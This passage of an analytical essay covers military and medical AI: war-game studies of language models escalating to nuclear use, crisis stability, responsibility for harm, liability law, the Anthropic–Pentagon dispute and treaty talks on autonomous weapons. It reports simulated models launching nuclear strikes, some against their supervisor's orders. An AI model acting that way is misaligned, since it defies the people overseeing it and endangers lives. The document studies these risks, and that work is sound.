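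Some of the gap between Payne's result and that of Jensen and colleagues arises because each game includes many decisions. An average game in the tournament had about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions in total. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would include at least one. The 95 percent figure may also be slightly too high, because it seems to cover every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats.

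The rules of Payne's game also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The gravest nuclear threats didn't count in full until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models could not see the point values, but they could see what they had gained each turn. In one scenario, they read that failure to strike first "means certain destruction". A model that followed these cues was partly doing what the game rewarded. The deadline games also had more threatening stories than the open-ended ones, so the deadline may not explain all of GPT-5.2's change.

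A scoring system can make peaceful conduct look warlike. Rivera and colleagues subtracted 2 points for de-escalation and added 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. GPT-4 averaged 9.78 points in the peaceful starting situation without committing any violent acts.

Touchent shows that translating a prompt or adding one sentence to it can greatly change how often a model launches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs when it was already winning, but never did so in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93 percent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37 percent with the same English prompt. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run. These rates do not predict what the models would advise a president, because launching carried no risk and the prompt required a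 win.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue from this sensitivity that calls to restrict such models are premature. They rebuilt the eight-country game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Almost eliminating the randomness in its answers lowered the average escalation score by 48 percent, and asking it to think about de-escalation before acting lowered it by 57 percent. But they tested only this model, in ten runs per setting, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. The same sensitivity also implies that a short prompt can make a model more aggressive.

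Neither models nor people face real danger in a war game, so a fair comparison puts both in the same exercise. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with teams of students in four simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent of the time in the second. Both the students and the models took more severe actions in the second round, so some of the escalation that researchers attribute to AI may come from the way crisis exercises unfold.

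The problem persists in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. But in all these experiments, the model made the decision. None compared officials who had AI advice with officials who did not, which is the comparison a defence ministry most needs.

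### How AI could calm a crisis

AI could also prevent false alarms. If two independent warning systems each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, both will do so on the same day only about once in a million days. Software that quickly compares satellite and radar data would have helped Petrov, who had to rely largely on his own judgment. Better surveillance can also reassure governments, because a government that can see its rival's missile units staying in their barracks has less reason to put its own on alert.

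These benefits have conditions. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, the two warnings are no longer independent. Developers have no data from a real nuclear missile attack, so they must train models on simulations. A government may also use the sensors that reassure it to find targets, which is what its rival fears.

Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide. If analysts need ten minutes of a missile's half-hour flight to confirm the launch, and software cuts this to two, the president gains eight minutes. This is a serious reply to the argument that AI leaves less time for decisions, but it holds only if leaders use the extra minutes to check the warning. If commanders plan to shoot eight minutes sooner, that time is lost.

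Governments can also overlook the loss of a drone more easily than the death of a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off. He said the strikes might have killed about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American plane nearby. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and within two days the United States bombed the militia it blamed.

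The case supports the stabilising argument, but Iran may also have been more willing to fire because nobody was on board the drone. Drones could make clashes more frequent while making each one less likely to escalate. If clashes doubled and the chance of each one escalating fell to a quarter of what it was, the overall risk would halve. If that chance fell only slightly, the risk would rise. There have been too few cases to say which is closer to the truth.

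### Why medicine has no close equivalent

An error by a military AI can lead to escalation if a rival mistakes it for an attack and responds with one of its own. In medicine, one patient's misdiagnosis seldom leads to another. A faulty program may misread a thousand scans, but each mistake comes from the program, not from an earlier patient's reaction. Infectious disease is a partial exception, since a patient with undetected measles can infect a whole waiting room, but even then the hospital has no rival that might retaliate.

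The nearest civilian case is the American stock market crash of May 6, 2010. Regulators later found that a fund's program had been selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace that depended on trading volume but not on price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At one point high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, before recovering much of the loss within about 20 minutes.

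The crash is a good illustration of a flash war because no single program had to malfunction to cause it. Its ending is less comparable, because nobody can halt both sides of a war at once or cancel a missile strike afterwards. In the crash, an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

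An invented example shows how rare errors add up. Suppose that AI systems make 50,000 military decisions during a crisis, that one in 10,000 is wrong, and that 2 percent of the errors provoke retaliation. The expected number of errors is five, and the chance of at least one retaliation is

1 − (1 − 0.0001 × 0.02)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent,

or roughly one in ten. A hospital whose program made 50,000 decisions with the same error rate could also expect five mistakes. They might kill five patients, but no other hospital would respond by harming five more.

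If the armed forces made ten times as many decisions, the chance of retaliation would rise to 63 percent. They would have to cut their error rate to a tenth to return that chance to its original level. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally provocative. In a real crisis, one faulty program could make several mistakes on the same day, and each additional mistake would look more deliberate.

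The number of retaliations depends on how likely each one is to provoke another. If that chance is always r, the expected total once the first has occurred is 1/(1 − r), which is two when r is 50 percent and ten when r is 90 percent. Governments can lower r with hotlines, pauses and a willingness to leave an attack unanswered, even if they can't make the software any more accurate.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

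According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The list omits North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control of these decisions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses less certainty that such assurances hold for every nuclear power.

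A promise that a human will make the final decision to launch may not cover the steps leading up to it. A president could personally decide to launch after AI had filtered the satellite data, estimated the enemy's intentions and drafted the options. Fujimoto and Benz point out that a 2022 American command strategy relies on AI to make sense of incoming information and includes integrating nuclear command and control as one of its five lines of effort. It is also unclear how the promise applies to weapons such as Status-6. A person might order the launch, but the drone would then have to navigate thousands of kilometres on its own, with little chance of being recalled.

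Other states cannot easily check a government's promise to require a human order before a launch. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from an allowed one that looked the same by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz note that no comparable test exists for AI. A government could show inspectors a launch procedure that requires a human order, then change the software the next day.

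States could still take steps that need less verification. CSET recommends that they explain the safeguards on their AI systems, involve senior decision makers in testing the systems they will rely on, and commit to restraint in attacks that use or target AI. Governments could also agree in advance how to notify each other when an autonomous weapon fires by mistake. If the mistake sank a ship, the side that lost it would receive a message before it responded, though it would still have to decide whether to believe it.

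## Who answers for harm done with military and medical AI

If an autonomous weapon sinks a foreign ship by mistake, a prompt message may prevent a war, but somebody still has to answer for the dead sailors. Answering for harm can mean four things. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, criminal liability concerns whom a court may punish, and compensation concerns who pays the victims or their families. Political accountability means that ministers or commanders have to explain the failure to a parliament or the public, and may lose their jobs over it. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, an insurer can compensate a patient whose doctors did nothing wrong, and a minister can resign over a strike that broke no law.

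### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when an AI system does harm and it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their argument is:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
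2. When an AI weapon picks targets by rules it has learned, neither its programmers nor its commander has both control and foresight.
3. The weapon can't be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
4. So if it kills the wrong people, nobody is responsible.

Sparrow adds that an army can fight justly only if somebody can take the blame for wrongful deaths, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control fully but are too young to take the blame.

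Responsibility for harm depends largely on what people must be able to control and foresee. A drunk driver doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, but he knows he is taking a serious risk and could have called a taxi. A commander can be in the same position. An officer who sends a drone to search for targets among hundreds of harmless vehicles can't say which one it might attack, but if the officer has read the test results, a wrongful attack is foreseeable.

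Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep changing their own rules while people use them. Developers usually freeze today's targeting models after training them, so testers can examine the version that soldiers will use. The models can still behave unpredictably in new conditions. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. But a commander who chooses to use such a model in a desert without testing it there can fairly be blamed for that choice.

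This leaves failures that no reasonable test would have revealed. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that nobody is necessarily to blame for these, provided the weapon meets a reliability standard that society has good reason to accept. A well-built bridge can likewise collapse in a freak flood without anyone being at fault. This is a good answer in principle, but governments have not agreed on such a standard for targeting software, and the civilians who would bear the risk would probably have little say in setting it.

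### Commanders, volunteers and scapegoats

The most common reply to Sparrow is that commanders answer for the decision to use a weapon, whatever it does afterwards. An artillery officer already answers for shells he can't steer after firing them. The reply is convincing about moral responsibility if the officer knew roughly how often the weapon fails.

Criminal liability is harder to establish. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty of their troops' crimes if they should have known about them and did not try to stop them. A drone can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to show that the commander personally committed one. Most war crimes in the statute require intent and knowledge, so an officer who carelessly trusted a bad program might deserve blame and military discipline without being a war criminal. This gap existed before AI, because the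 same is true of an officer who carelessly trusted a bad map.

Armed forces could also assign responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a senior person should accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon before anybody uses it, even for failures that nobody could foresee. The public would then know whom to question. But agreeing to take responsibility doesn't make someone deserve blame for an unforeseeable fault, so the proposal provides political accountability more than moral responsibility. Its main benefit may come before any accident, because a general who will lose their job if the weapon fails has a good reason to check how it performed in tests.

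Others want to prevent the gap by designing weapons so that people keep meaningful human control, a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 began using in 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, so that it holds back when they would want it to. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must also understand what it can do and recognise their moral responsibility for what it does.

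By this standard, approving each attack is neither enough nor always necessary. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds without seeing the evidence lacks meaningful control. The crew of a ship's automatic gun may have meaningful control without approving any shots, if they know what the gun will fire at and switch it on only when nothing else is nearby. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the principle doesn't address AI's technical failures, such as performance that drifts over time. An officer who understood a model well on the day it was tested might understand it much less well six months later.

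Keeping a person involved can also create a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

In a similar civilian case, an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television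 show, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was the only person to face criminal charges, although many others had also contributed to the failure.

An attentive driver could probably have stopped that car, but even an attentive officer may be unable to spot an error with only a few seconds per target. A rule that requires human approval will therefore produce more scapegoats unless it also gives the officer the time, evidence and authority to disagree with the machine.

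### After a missed tumour

Suppose an AI screening program gives a low risk score to a mammogram that shows a tumour. Because of the score, the image is read by only one radiologist, who also misses the tumour. A year later the patient finds a lump.

The hospital still has the image, the radiologist's report and, if its system stores them, the program's score and markings. Another radiologist can look at the same image and say whether the tumour was visible. To win a malpractice claim, the patient generally has to show that her care fell below the accepted professional standard and that the delay harmed her. Both can be difficult to show, because relying on the program may be the accepted standard if most hospitals do so, and the tumour might have been just as dangerous a year earlier.

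An injured patient may also have a claim against the program's maker. In the European Union, a new product liability directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Patients have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption. It can also be liable for defects that it introduces later through an update.

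To prove that a screening program was defective, a patient would have to show that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, for instance because it performed badly on women with dense breasts and the maker had not warned hospitals. A single missed tumour doesn't prove this, since even the AI-supported screening in the MASAI trial missed some cancers.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices go through the easier 510(k) process, which generally doesn't protect their makers from such claims. American patients may therefore find it easier to sue over a device that the FDA examined less closely.

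The regulator can act even if no one sues, and a report of one mistake may help it find others. But the hospital first has to notice that the software contributed to the mistake.

The malpractice system often fails injured patients too. In a 1991 study of New York hospital records, Russell Localio and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of injuries caused by negligence led to a malpractice claim. David Studdert and colleagues (2006) examined 1,452 American claims and found that they took an average of five years from injury to resolution. For every dollar that patients received, 54 cents went to lawyers, experts, courts and other administrative costs.

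Some countries avoid much of this by separating compensation from blame. New Zealand's public accident scheme pays for many injuries caused by treatment, whether or not anyone was negligent, and Sweden's patient insurance pays for many avoidable ones. Such a scheme could compensate victims of medical AI even if the philosophers are right that nobody deserves blame. The drawback for patients is that a scheme that ignores fault puts less pressure on careless hospitals.

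### After a wrong strike

If software proposes a house as a target, an officer approves it, and the missile kills most of a family, the survivors may not know which country fired it, let alone that AI was involved, and the army usually investigates itself.

Such an inquiry can end without punishment, as it did after an American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called it a "righteous strike", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after journalists had challenged its account. The Air Force's inspector general found errors but no violation of law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. This was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because people had made the decisions and there is no public evidence that AI chose the target.

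A state can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and requires it to compensate for violations if the case demands. In practice, other states normally have to bring such claims, and the government of a victim's family may be weak, hostile to them or on the side that fired. The family can't easily sue in its own country either. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that Italian courts had to respect Germany's immunity even for Nazi war crimes.

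American courts offer victims little more. The law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims from combat in wartime and claims that arise abroad. The government can also withhold secret evidence. Sullivan adds that judges in national security cases defer heavily to officials, who have reasons to present new technology as effective and lawful.

Contractors also have defences. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court protected companies from claims over the design of military equipment if three conditions were met. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the company must have warned the government of any dangers the company knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to tell an army about known faults,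 but the civilians at risk do not receive the warning.

After the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the victims sued the US government and companies that had built the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected all the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the 248 Iranian victims $61.8 million, or about $249,000 per victim, without admitting legal liability. The families received this money because Iran had taken the United States to the International Court of Justice.

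Most victims of war have no such support. Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments to civilians harmed by its operations, but the Pentagon reported that it made none in 2020. Armed forces could adopt the no-fault principle by paying whenever a strike kills a civilian, even if nobody made a mistake. Families would still need a way to prove who had fired, and the force responsible would have to accept that the victims were civilians.

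Political accountability can also take years. A Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 70 civilians in June 2015, and the Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge its role until late 2019. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the United States had still not published its findings. In medicine, a patient can usually demand her records without political involvement.

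### Whether a supplier can set limits

A company that fears its product will do harm may try to restrict how customers use it. Makers of medical devices state an intended use, and a hospital that ignores it takes on more of the legal risk. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether an AI company can restrict how a military uses its product.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic during talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing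 law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in mass surveillance.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a legal category for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions, although that would have treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

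The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged its use of each law in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

| Question | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
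|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, it has no access to Claude once the Pentagon has installed it | The Pentagon had ample support for thinking so, since Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude |
| Why did the government act? | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it received prompt notice and a chance to respond |

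The courts' statements about Claude are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Anthropic can't switch Claude off on a military network, but it can train a model in advance to refuse certain tasks, and soldiers might discover the refusal in the middle of an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained" models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. That concern is reasonable for any model an army doesn't train itself. However, the two restrictions in dispute were only clauses in a contract. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. She also noted that a 2025 refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government often cited, involved the ordinary commercial version.

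The evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage is thin. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no sign of "maliciousness". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that same day that the administration was trying to work out how to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats.

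Both rulings still stood in late November. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its information systems, including those that contractors run for it, but it may not enforce the wider ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. On October 13, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing a month later. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

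Even if Anthropic wins its case, it will not gain a right to limit how the Pentagon uses AI. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers. One supplier can therefore refuse to sell, but it has little power over an army that can buy a similar model elsewhere. There is a good democratic argument for leaving suppliers with little power, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. But if armies may use AI for any lawful purpose, the limits on that use depend on how much the law forbids.

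### Treaty talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. States' positions range from supporting a ban to opposing any new law.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Recognising a tank is much easier than recognising that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, and a simple prohibition is harder to evade than a list of conditions. The same convention also set a precedent in 1995 by banning blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. But blinding lasers had limited military value, while autonomous guidance already helps drones get past jamming. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people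 would also be hard to verify, since a software update could turn a drone that attacks only vehicles into one that also attacks people.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably, and to restrict the others by type of target, area and length of operation. Commanders could set many of these limits before launch, so jamming would not cancel them. The limits would also make it easier to foresee what a weapon might do, which is one of the things Matthias and Sparrow say is missing. Short of a complete ban on autonomous weapons, these limits would do the most to close the responsibility gap, but only if armies obeyed them.

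Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any system that needs machine learning to work, carries the particular risks of machine learning, and helps to decide on the use of lethal force, even if it only gives advice. This definition would exclude the old radar-hunting Harpy but include Maven and Lavender. They criticise one influential definition of autonomous weapons for covering only machines that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which would exclude most of the weapons armies have.

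Russia maintains that existing law is enough. Armies must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. A commander who launches a drone that can't tell a bus from a tank is already breaking the law. Supporters of this view can also argue that a detailed treaty might be out of date before it entered into force. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did, and that companies, not governments, lead its development. But existing law sets only general duties and largely leaves each army to judge whether it has met them. It doesn't specify how long a drone may search or how much time an officer needs to check a target. Jurist reports that most governments at the November 2026 review conference in Geneva thought the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The United States preferred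 voluntary norms.

A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol at that conference. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes from a pro-treaty standpoint how little of the group's proposal survived. The proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Under the text at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

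The resulting two-year mandate allows experts to draft a text but leaves the text's legal status open. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that the experts had no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view is defensible, since the experts could still write a good text. But Russia and the United States gave up very little, and either can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as it could in 2026.

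Supporters of a treaty could negotiate without them, as other states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Many countries destroyed their stocks, although the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Such commitments can be fragile, however. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine ban after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they wanted mines for their own defence. A country that expects to face Russian drones may be equally reluctant to give up autonomous drones.

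Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out systems that only recommend targets, such as Gospel, Lavender and Maven. It also would not necessarily give a bereaved family the right to see an army's records or to sue.
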